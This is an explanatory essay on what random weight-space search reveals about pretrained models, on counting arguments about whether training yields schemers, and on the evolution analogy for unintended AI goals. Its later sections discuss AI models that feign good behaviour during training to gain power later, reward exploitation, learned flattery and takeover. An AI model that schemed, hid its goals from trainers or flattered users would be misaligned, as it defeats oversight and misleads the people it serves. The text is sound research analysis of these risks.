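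The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, so Gan and Isola call the altered models specialists. They ranked 500 altered copies on each of seven tasks and calculated 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. This measure is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on another. It rose with model size. But it would also move towards 1 if the differences between copies were mostly luck, so a high value isn't clear proof of specialised skill.

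A much smaller experiment suggests why pretraining matters. Gan and Isola made 1,000 randomly altered copies of a small network designed to continue curves, such as waves and straight lines, and looked for one that continued a particular line well. Without pretraining, none of the copies did. After pretraining on a mixture of curves, the copies produced many different continuations, and some fitted the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes didn't help. Varied pretraining seems to produce weights that small changes can turn towards many useful behaviours.

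### Five thousand guesses and a vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with its own random change to the weights.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

No copy builds on another, so all 5,000 can run at once. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with GRPO, with an older reinforcement learning method called PPO, and with evolution strategies, giving each about the same amount of training compute. These are their accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly released model with 7 billion weights:

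| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 (competition maths) | MBPP (programming) | USPTO (chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 27.2% |
| PPO | 69.0% | 63.1% | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| GRPO | 68.5% | 63.5% | 70.8% | 51.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 71.0% | 69.9% | 72.0% | 45.2% |
| RandOpt | 85.0% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 43.0% |

The table favours RandOpt because it uses 50 answers per question and the other methods use one. When Gan and Isola applied voting over 50 answers to the other three methods too, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown.

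Some of the gain also came from better answer formatting. With a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mix.

### Leaving the weights alone

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* but disputed the explanation. They first showed that randomly changing just one layer of the model recovers much of the improvement, and then stopped changing the weights at all.

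At each step, a language model gives a score, called a logit, to every word or word fragment that could come next. Dufour and colleagues drew a list of random numbers, one for each score, and added them to the scores. Each list makes some words slightly more likely and others less likely, and it stayed the same across all steps and questions. They tested many lists on 200 examples and took a vote among the answers produced with the best 50, as in RandOpt.

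On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to all the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of guesses (1,000) and 80.7% with five times as many. In a second, fairer comparison, which used Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 guesses for both methods, the two did about equally well. They were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and changing only the output did better on three and worse on three.

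Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Voting can greatly improve accuracy even when no voter is an expert. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and a 10% chance of giving each of six different wrong answers. A single voter is usually wrong, but if 50 vote independently, the right answer gets the most votes more than 99% of the time.

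To measure the effect of voting alone, the researchers sampled 50 attempts from the original model, with some randomness in its word choices, and chose the final answer by vote. Without any search, this method scored 77.7% on MATH-500. On Countdown, with Gan and Isola's code, it scored 92.0%, compared with 91.8% for random changes to the weights. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for this kind of voting on the same model and task, which made the contribution of the weight changes look much larger.

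Selection matters more when the original model is weak, because a vote among mostly bad answers can settle on a wrong one. Selection works only because each random list stays fixed, so a list that does well on the 200 examples tends to do well on new questions. If each question used new random lists, there would be nothing to select.

A better score on the chemistry test can mean little. The task is to sort reactions into ten types, and always naming the most common type would score 31.9%. All three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9% with both methods. One of them had started at 7.0%, so it gained almost 25 points but did no better than it would have by giving the same answer every time.

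Small changes to the weights may work largely by shifting the output scores. Dufour and colleagues estimated those shifts from how steeply each score changes with the weights. When a change to the weights altered the model's preferred next word, the estimate predicted the same new word 89.7% of the time. In image classifiers tested on unfamiliar kinds of image, random changes to the weights helped the group they did worst on by at most one point, while random changes to the output helped by five or six.

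The researchers say their results show that these gains do not require useful structure near the pretrained weights, but do not rule it out. Their language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights, and larger models might benefit from weight changes in ways that output changes can't copy. Their own method is also a random search, so on their account guessing near a pretrained model still works, but they question whether the guesses find hidden experts.

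### Looking for a single expert

If the neighbourhood is full of experts, the best single copy should do well without a vote. Dufour and colleagues found that the best copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 11 points on the Countdown examples used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could explain most of that difference. If 5,000 copies were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 11 points above the average.

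In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) tried a cleverer search called Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the guesses scored so far and uses it to choose the next one, weighing the predicted score against the prediction's uncertainty. To keep the search manageable, the researchers considered only combinations of 64 random directions in weight space. The method learns from earlier guesses, as a hill climber does, but it never calculates a slope.

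With 200 guesses, it matched or slightly beat the best single copy from 1,000 RandOpt guesses in most settings. It raised the average accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Countdown from 15.5% to 19.7%, compared with 18.9% for RandOpt. A vote among the 20 best copies scored 50.4%, so nearly all the improvement still came from combining answers.

On MATH-500, the better search mostly found weights that happened to do well on the selection examples. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score on those examples rose from 58.0% to 63.8%, while accuracy on new problems fell from 41.0% to 40.4%. The drop is small, but the result shows the risk of searching hard against a small set of examples.

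One run suggests that strong single experts exist. Among ten searches on the 3-billion-weight model, one found a copy that scored 34.5% on new Countdown problems, while the next best scored 21.3%. Later searches did not find the same region of weight space again, even along the same 64 directions. These results are preliminary, but they are consistent with slight improvements being common near a pretrained model and large ones being rare.

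### Evolution strategies on language models

Unlike RandOpt, evolution strategies build each step on the one before. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use them to adjust every weight in models with billions of weights. It used only 30 altered copies of the model per step, while earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The method needs only a final score, and it saves memory by avoiding backpropagation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies it to a task that is awkward for ordinary gradient training because the score depends on how a model's answer compares with its separate report of whether it knows the answer.

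Qiu and colleagues reported that evolution strategies beat both PPO and GRPO on Countdown for all seven models they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and found the opposite:

| Countdown accuracy, evolution strategies / GRPO | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
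| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% / 14.8% | 53.0% / 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% / 14.5% | 15.2% / 37.6% |

The two teams' results differed more for GRPO than for evolution strategies, so the large advantage the first team found for evolution strategies may be due in large part to how it set up reinforcement learning. On three other sets of maths problems, Abdi and colleagues found that the two methods scored within about four points of each other.

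*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) also reports similar scores for evolution strategies and GRPO, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. After 100 steps, evolution strategies scored slightly higher on three of four tasks and about seven points lower on the fourth, chemistry.

Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough to guide a step through 4 billion dimensions. A formula derived by Hoy and colleagues implies that the slope along such a step is typically no more than about 1/11,000 of the slope along the gradient, so nearly all of the step is random movement. But movement in most directions hardly affects the score, so the random part does little harm, while the small useful part adds up over many steps.

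The random part also moves the model a long way. If a weight has no effect on the score, each step changes it by the step size times an average of random numbers, one per copy. The variance of that change is the step size squared divided by the number of copies. Adding this up over all the steps and all the weights gives

distance² ≈ step size² × number of steps × number of weights / number of copies

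With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the calculated distance is 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. Training with GRPO on the same tasks moved the model by only 1.0 and 1.8. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for evolution strategies.

### Equal scores, different side effects

Hoy and colleagues used each method to train copies of the model on all four tasks in turn. The final scores on those tasks averaged about 74% for evolution strategies and 75% for GRPO. They also gave the models two tests that were not part of the training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original model scored 77.5%. Evolution strategies lowered this to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, evolution strategies raised the score by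 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

Abdi and colleagues saw more severe forgetting. They trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did. The comparison covered only one model, one new task and one old ability.

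The random movement is a likely cause of the forgetting. When Hoy and colleagues pushed the model in purely random directions, its scores on the two outside tests fell much as they did when the team pushed it further in the direction evolution strategies had taken. If so, the forgetting depends partly on settings such as the number of copies. By the distance formula, using four times as many copies would halve the random movement, but neither team tested whether this protects old abilities.

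The models produced by the two methods do not seem to lie in separate basins. Hoy and colleagues moved in a straight line from one finished model to the other and found no sharp drop in accuracy on the trained tasks along the way. The BERT models that relied on different rules lay in separate basins, but these two models differed on other tests even though they were in the same region and had similar scores on the trained tasks.

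Evolution strategies can also have fewer side effects than reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the training included a penalty, while models trained with evolution strategies kept behaving reasonably. They think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many altered copies of a model, and a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights would not raise that average much. This mechanism is plausible, but results from conciseness training are weak evidence about rewards that a model can exploit in many ways.

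### What pretraining had already settled

These experiments weaken the contrast between gradient descent and random search after pretraining. Near a capable pretrained model, random search can find changes that raise a test score about as much as a search that follows the slope. Gan and Isola conclude that the choice of method matters little at that stage. The critique by Dufour and colleagues supports this, since voting alone produced much of the gain.

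But all these searches began from weights that gradient descent had found. When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on networks without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights. In each search, the guesses were drawn from close to one model, not from the full range of models that do well on the task, so they inherited most of that model's knowledge and habits. RandOpt's success is therefore no evidence that a random draw from all of weight space would resemble a trained model, even if the draw fitted the training data.

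It is also unclear how far guessing can go beyond what the pretrained model can nearly do. In Gan and Isola's experiments, the gains levelled off as the number of guesses grew. They suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to guess. The tasks were mostly short problems whose answers a program can check. A developer who replaced GRPO with evolution strategies might see the same score on such a task, but would still have to retest the model on everything else it is supposed to do.

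## Can an AI's goals be predicted by counting the models that would pass training?

Counting the models that would pass training is not enough to predict an AI's goals, because training can be far more likely to produce some of them than others. The best-known counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training as a means to goals its trainers did not intend. Critics have shown that the simplest version of this argument fails, but that does not show that scheming is unlikely.

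### More ways to be a schemer

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an AI that pursues goals and understands how its training works. Suppose its developers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes it to care about results. Three kinds of model would score well without scheming. One wants gold coins, another wants something that nearly always comes with them, such as round gold objects, and a third wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something else, and earns the reward in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. The counting argument then has four steps:

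1. A model that does well without scheming must have a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness for all time.
3. There are therefore more schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

The second step requires scheming to be a good plan for most of these goals. The usual argument is that training has little left to correct in a model with high scores, so the model can keep its goals until it is able to act on them. Carlsmith is unsure that this would work, because training keeps adjusting the weights, and a schemer's goal could drift if schemers with different goals all behave alike in training. The model also needs a realistic chance of gaining power in time to serve its goals.

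The third step counts goals, but there may be infinitely many of them. Carlsmith therefore uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to each set of goals.

He calls the move from the third step to the fourth the strict counting argument, and does not rely on it. He compares it to guessing where Bob will have dinner. Suppose a town has 20 Chinese restaurants, two Mexican ones and two Thai ones. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, there is an 83% chance that he eats Chinese food. But if he picks a cuisine first and we don't know his favourite, one in three is a more natural guess for that chance. SGD might likewise favour one class of model over another, regardless of how many models are in each.

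Carlsmith also warns against ignoring how strongly training selects. Factories reliably build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal that does well in training. If each step of gradient descent could halve the remaining options, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. However, those steps would have to favour non-schemers. Models that give the same answers on the training data have the same loss, so SGD can select against schemers only if scheming harms performance or an inductive bias works against it.

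Carlsmith finds the hazy counting argument more persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so unless we have a good reason to expect training to avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits this argument is unprincipled. The number of goals still matters to him, because he would not worry in the same way about an AI that behaves well only to get its developers raises. Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

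### Simpler goals

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes a case where two rules fit the training data equally well. A model learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and then has to classify the same shapes with their colours swapped. It could go by colour or by shape. He reports that trained models always go by colour, whereas an even draw between the two rules would pick colour only half the time. He concludes that we have to study inductive biases to predict which of several equally good models training will produce.

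One possibility he considers is that training finds the simplest model that fits, whatever path it takes. Carlsmith describes how Hubinger then breaks down a model's complexity:

complexity = world model + planning procedure + goal

If schemers and non-schemers have the same knowledge of the world and plan in the same way, only their goals differ. A non-schemer's goal has to match what the developers reward, which may be complicated. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available, since almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to scheme.

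Carlsmith thinks this saves only a very small share of a model's weights. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million weights on average, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. The two kinds of model differ only in the weights needed to connect a concept they already have to whatever sets their goals.

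Scheming also takes extra reasoning. If a model can perform 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input, and uses ten of them to work out that it should play along, that is 0.1% of its computation, a thousand times the share of weights that a simpler goal could save. Carlsmith therefore expects the disadvantage of the extra reasoning to outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal, though both may be too small to affect training.

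His estimate treats weights and computation as resources for earning reward. Simplicity could matter much more as an inductive bias. Under the formula for random networks, making a function 20 bits simpler could raise the upper limit on its probability by a factor of about a million, however large the rest of the model is. But the formula comes from experiments on simple input-output functions, and it is unclear whether SGD similarly favours simpler goals.

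### The same argument applied to addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to find one that overfits.

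Their example is an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums (0 to 19,998), so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums. The training data contained 992 problems, and more than 10^430,096,561 of these functions answer all of them correctly.

The real network generalised to new problems, but nearly all of these functions fail on them. A function drawn at random from them has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right. To score 50%, it would have to be right on some set of about 50 million problems. There are fewer than 2^100,000,000 such sets, and the chance of being right on all of any one set is about 1 in 19,999^50,000,000. Multiplying these shows that the chance of scoring 50% is less than 1 in 10^184,000,000.

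Commenting on a draft of the essay, Carlsmith emphasised that he found the hazy argument more compelling than the strict one. Belrose and Pope replied that the hazy argument has the same flaw. There are also lots of ways to overfit, and many researchers once expected large networks to do so, but the evidence proved them wrong.

The parallel shows that we can't infer what training will produce from how most functions that fit the training data behave, but it doesn't show that networks always generalise as developers want. The BERT models all did well on the usual test, yet some failed completely on sentences with the subject and object swapped. A schemer would also do well on ordinary new examples, so success at addition is weak evidence about whether a model would misbehave in rarer situations.

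Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Developers test models on held-out data and can abandon designs that fail, so modern networks succeed partly because of methods that people had to find. For example, the ten-layer network with widely spread starting weights fitted its training data but often generalised badly. A schemer would try to pass any test it recognised, which would make it harder for developers to find methods that prevent scheming.

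### Choosing a chord at random

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome an equal probability. Coins and dice seem to support the principle because people design them to be fair. If every orientation of a resting die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. The principle would also give every event a probability of 50% if the outcomes were divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

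Bertrand's paradox shows the problem more clearly. Draw a circle and an equilateral triangle inside it, with all three corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

- Pick a random point along a radius, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. It is longer than the side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2.
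- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than the side when the second point falls between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the chance is 1/3.
- Pick a random point inside the circle, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. It is longer than the side if the point is less than half a radius from the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the chance is 1/4.

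Each of the three methods chooses some quantity uniformly, but a uniform choice of one quantity can be an uneven choice of another. The question has no single answer until we know what process produces the chord. If someone spins a pointer twice to mark the two ends, the answer is 1/3. The single unit with 27 weight settings had the same ambiguity, because drawing uniformly from the weight settings gave a different chance of a constant output than drawing uniformly from the functions.

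According to Belrose and Pope, most philosophers conclude that the principle is false. The philosopher Michael Huemer keeps a restricted version that lets us spread probability evenly only over the more fundamental variables, which explain the others. For the pointer, those variables would be its two resting positions, not the length of the chord. Belrose and Pope reject this version too.

A commenter on the essay defended counting by arguing that most AIs would care about the wrong things under every reasonable measure. Agreement between measures can support a conclusion. All three methods for the chord, for example, give a chance of at least 1/4. But another commenter asked why this reasoning would not also rule out successful image classifiers and language assistants. Useful assistants are a tiny share of possible models under most measures that ignore training, yet developers build them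 regularly.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges raises a similar objection to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing the book's reasoning to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Evolution builds on what already works, and working proteins often resemble each other. For example, the proteins that let humans see red and green are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data instead of drawing from all possible minds.

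This is a good objection to treating future AIs as random draws from all possible minds. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who counts only models that already do well in training. The climber on the switch panel quickly reached a perfect score, but that did not determine the positions of the 50 unscored switches. Human data could still make training much more likely to find successful models with some goals than with others. Gyges accepts that the more likely goals need not be good, since some values about humans are bad for humans.

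### Counting programs instead of functions

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer. They argued that we should count programs or weight settings instead, since many different ones can produce the same function.

This reverses the prediction about addition. Suppose we write a program as a string of zeros and ones, each chosen by a coin flip. If the shortest program for addition takes 800 bits, about as much as 100 characters of text, one string in 2^800 starts with it, and the remaining bits can be anything. A table of random answers would match all 992 training problems only about once in 2^14,173 tries. So among the strings that match all the training problems, those that add are more than 2^13,000 times as common as tables of random answers.

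A shorter description leaves more bits free, so more complete strings contain it. For this reason, one commenter calls the counting and simplicity arguments two sides of the same coin. Belrose and Pope object that a simplicity argument could also predict overfitting, because a network could give the same answer to every problem outside the training data, which is simpler than adding. But that network would have to store the 992 training answers, which takes about 14,000 bits unless it can compress them, and the shortest way to compress them may be to add.

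Counting programs does not by itself show that schemers are more common. A program that adds correctly unless the first number is 7,777 fits the training data perfectly if that number never comes up, but it needs extra bits to describe the exception. A schemer is similar, because it behaves well until it has an opportunity to gain power. Its probability depends on how many bits this exception adds and how many a simpler goal saves. Many exceptions are also possible, so together they could be likely even if each one is unlikely.

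A neural network is not a random string of code either. Belrose and Pope point out that Solomonoff induction, the theory behind this kind of count, describes an ideal reasoner that no computer could implement. Counting weight settings is closer to real training, but we would have to measure how much of weight space leads to scheming, and we can't do that by listing possible goals.

A commenter writing after the release of GPT-5 pointed out another difference between scheming and overfitting. The counting argument about scheming concerns powerful AIs that can already plan and deceive effectively. Very few possible networks can do both, so successful scheming looks unlikely in a count of all networks, but that rarity no longer matters if we assume that training has produced those abilities. The commenter agreed that counting gives almost no evidence of danger from models that lack them.

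### The missing premise

The argument becomes valid if we include the probability of each model:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers × their average probability) / (number of non-schemers × their average probability)

Suppose that, among the models that would pass training, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 1,000 to 1. If training is a tenth as likely to produce the average schemer as the average non-schemer, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of a schemer. If it is 100,000 times less likely to produce the average schemer, the odds are 100 to 1 against. The fourth step of the counting argument therefore needs the further premise that any bias against individual schemers is too weak to cancel their greater number.

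Research on volume gives some information about these probabilities, at least for guess and check. Simple functions tend to have more volume, but the experiments did not test whether scheming is simple in the relevant sense. The closest comparison is the poisoned image network, which had less local volume than a normal one. This is weak evidence about schemers, because a schemer would do well on most new inputs, unlike the poisoned network. SGD can also favour different solutions than guess and check does, especially when data are scarce.

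If the training path matters, as it did with BERT, one safe model is limited evidence that the next will be safe. The order in which a model learns things also matters, and Hubinger makes a separate argument for this case. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals that usually lead to reward. Refining them soon helps less and less, while learning more about the world still helps a lot. So the model will probably understand its training before its goals exactly match what the developers want.

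At that point, SGD could connect the model's goals to its knowledge of what the developers want. Hubinger expects this to be a long and difficult route, because every slightly wrong connection loses some reward. Alternatively, SGD could make the model's rough goals longer-term, which would give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith finds this worrying but questions whether SGD could do it in small steps. If a slightly longer-term goal brings no extra reward until the model also plans around it, the gradient won't push the model towards that goal. The BERT results don't show which of these routes a capable AI would take.

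Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

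These reasons address the missing premise, but they only weakly support such a low number. A model that writes out its reasoning can complete a long chain over many passes through the network. Ordinary language also requires sharp changes, since adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. The counts do not establish Carlsmith's 25% either. Observed cases of deception may be better evidence than further counting.

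### Does a model have a goal slot?

Counting goals makes most sense if a model stores its goal in one place, a goal slot, and pursues it using separate knowledge and planning abilities. SGD could then replace the goal without changing the rest of the model. Carlsmith calls this structure clean goal-directedness. In messy goal-directedness, goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together in habits that particular situations trigger, as when a person doesn't want a cookie until they walk past the jar.

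If a model has a goal slot that explains its behaviour, Huemer's version of the principle of indifference might let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The addition example would then no longer refute the argument for scheming. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and reject it. They think a goal is just a compact way for people to describe patterns in behaviour. They also consider a separate goal slot inefficient, because the model would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case a different goal needed it.

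Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it flexibly. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose surgical plans, and a second model picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that with enough plans to choose from, the system would exploit flaws in the risk estimate. It might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is a plausible example of an internal objective that does not lead to scheming, though preventing all surgery would still be a serious failure.

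Rejecting goal slots also leaves open how an AI will behave in unfamiliar situations. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at small black dots, and on Belrose and Pope's view there may be no exact fact about whether it is aiming at flies or at dots. We can still ask what the frog will do when it sees a dot that is not a fly. We can also ask what an AI will do when it has a chance to gain power, without assuming that it has a goal slot. Belrose and Pope agree that it is an open question which patterns from the training data will shape a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

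Carlsmith accepts that real models may be messy, and thinks this could make it harder for training to produce a schemer. SGD would have to redirect many habits instead of changing one goal. A messy schemer might also perform worse. He imagines two equally capable workers on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who took the job to raise money for animal charities. The second would probably be less efficient, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as what he wants.

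But messy goals do not rule out scheming. People have messy goals too, and some work as spies in governments they despise. Carlsmith also expects tasks that require flexible planning in varied situations to favour more explicit reasoning about goals. A model trained on long, varied projects may therefore come closer to having a goal slot than one trained to answer short questions.

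## Does human evolution show that training produces unintended goals?

Human evolution shows that hill climbing can produce creatures whose goals differ from what it selects for. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or which goals an AI would acquire, because AI training differs from evolution in ways that could make a mismatch more or less likely.

### Drives that worked at the time

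Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the evolution argument in *You Don't Get What You Train For*, a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the book's online supplements. Natural selection kept genes that helped their carriers reproduce. Yet people want sweet food, sex and companionship for their own sake, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. A model trained to be helpful would acquire drives that accompanied helpfulness during training, then satisfy them in other ways once it had more options.

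One supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains how such drives arise. A squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring only if its brain understood winter, food and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had such a brain, so an urge to hide nuts spread instead. Drives like this can be crude. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but they ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

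Human appetite has a similar history. To make people want nutrition itself, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, genes for knowing which tastes go with healthy food, and genes connecting that knowledge to appetite. A sweet tooth needed only a connection between taste buds and an existing reward system. Suppose each of these changes occurs in one birth in a million, and the three for nutrition are useless separately. Then one birth in a million has the sweet tooth, but only one in a billion billion has all three changes for nutrition. The three could also accumulate one at a time by luck, so the real odds would be less extreme.

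The argument from human evolution depends on the route evolution took. Hill climbing keeps whatever change improves the score now, and later changes build on it. If a sweet tooth already brings 90% of the benefit of eating well, a drive that tracked nutrition more closely could add at most the other 10%, so selection for it is weak. Belrose and Pope object to counting arguments on the grounds that training almost never finds most of the functions that fit the data. Their objection doesn't refute this argument, because it doesn't treat people as a random draw from all the creatures that could reproduce well.

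Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit a messy set of goals from them. They suggest flattery as an early example. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter. The training data are also ambiguous, because "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" usually lead to the same answer.

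The book draws a stronger conclusion, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The squirrel's history can't support that by itself, since a drive that developed alongside helpful behaviour might be close to what the developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that most of the goals that could lead an AI to act friendly would have terrible results if a powerful AI pursued them hard. That is a claim about the number of possible goals, and like the counting argument for scheming, it lacks a premise about how likely training is to produce each one.

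### Does training favour a planner?

Squirrels' urges do little damage partly because squirrels plan poorly. People can plan well enough to build farms and factories to satisfy their urges, so the argument is more worrying if training tends to produce models that search for plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a reason to expect this. It calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if the model itself searches for outputs that do well by some objective of its own.

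Their argument starts from the claim that difficult tasks require complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple models. A compact search procedure can produce complicated behaviour. Suppose a model has to give the best route between any two of 1,000 towns. It could store 999,000 answers, one for each start and destination, or a map of a few thousand roads and a procedure for searching it. A general planner is compact in the same way, but it needs a goal. Training checks only the planner's behaviour, so the goal could be any simple one that produced good plans during training.

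*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) accepts that search often has a short description but questions whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. Its extreme example is a sorting program that shuffles a list until it is in order. This guess-and-check program is very short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. A slightly longer program that inserts each item in its place needs at most 45 comparisons.

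Human programmers often prefer short programs because they take less time to write. A neural network usually has a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of computation for each output, so a shorter procedure doesn't reduce either. Any computation the network uses to compare plans is unavailable for rules of thumb that might work better. Evolution has more reason to favour short procedures because a small genome has to specify everything evolution builds. According to the post, gradient descent should therefore favour something closer to a large collection of rules, except in tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving random mazes.

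Wentworth replied that this describes only brute-force search, which lists candidates and scores each one. He uses "search" to mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Such a method can be efficient because some tricks work on many kinds of problem. For example, a route planner can first ignore the roads and use straight-line distance to decide which towns are worth considering. The method can also be applied to parts of a problem. If a route from Los Angeles to Seattle passes through Sacramento, the same method can plan each leg.

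The post's author accepted that general tricks are a strong reason to expect search, but thought reuse would matter only in networks that run the same weights repeatedly. An ordinary Transformer uses each weight once per pass, so it needs separate weights for each round of an internal search. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished draft, uses this as its main argument against inner search. A single gene can help build a brain cell that fires repeatedly, whereas gradient descent would have to build each round of a loop separately. The draft's author stopped writing after finding a paper in which simplified Transformers had learned a version of gradient descent. The author later decided that the training problems in that paper were too unusual to refute the general claim.

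Gradient descent is also better at building parts that work only together than the draft suggests. The draft's reason is that gradient descent improves each weight separately, but it only calculates the slopes separately and then changes all the weights at once. The networks that learned small parity rules did so by growing several weights together.

Language models have another way to loop, because they read their own output. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 126 layers, performs about 500 operations in sequence for each word or word fragment. If it writes 1,000 words or fragments of reasoning, it can perform up to 500,000 operations in sequence, using the same weights each time. A model that plans this way doesn't need to fit the whole search into one pass, but developers may find its written reasoning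 easier to monitor.

It is therefore unclear how strongly gradient descent favours planning. *Searching for Search* notes that we have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks, and that we don't even have a clear definition of search. The evolution argument doesn't depend on the answer, because shallow drives can also lead to behaviour that nobody intended. But without a planner to find new ways of satisfying them, those drives would be less likely to produce the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

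### Does a bigger information channel help or hurt?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent can store far more information in a network than a genome can hold, and they think this makes an honest or friendly AI less likely. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simple substitute. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it relies less on simple substitutes like caring.

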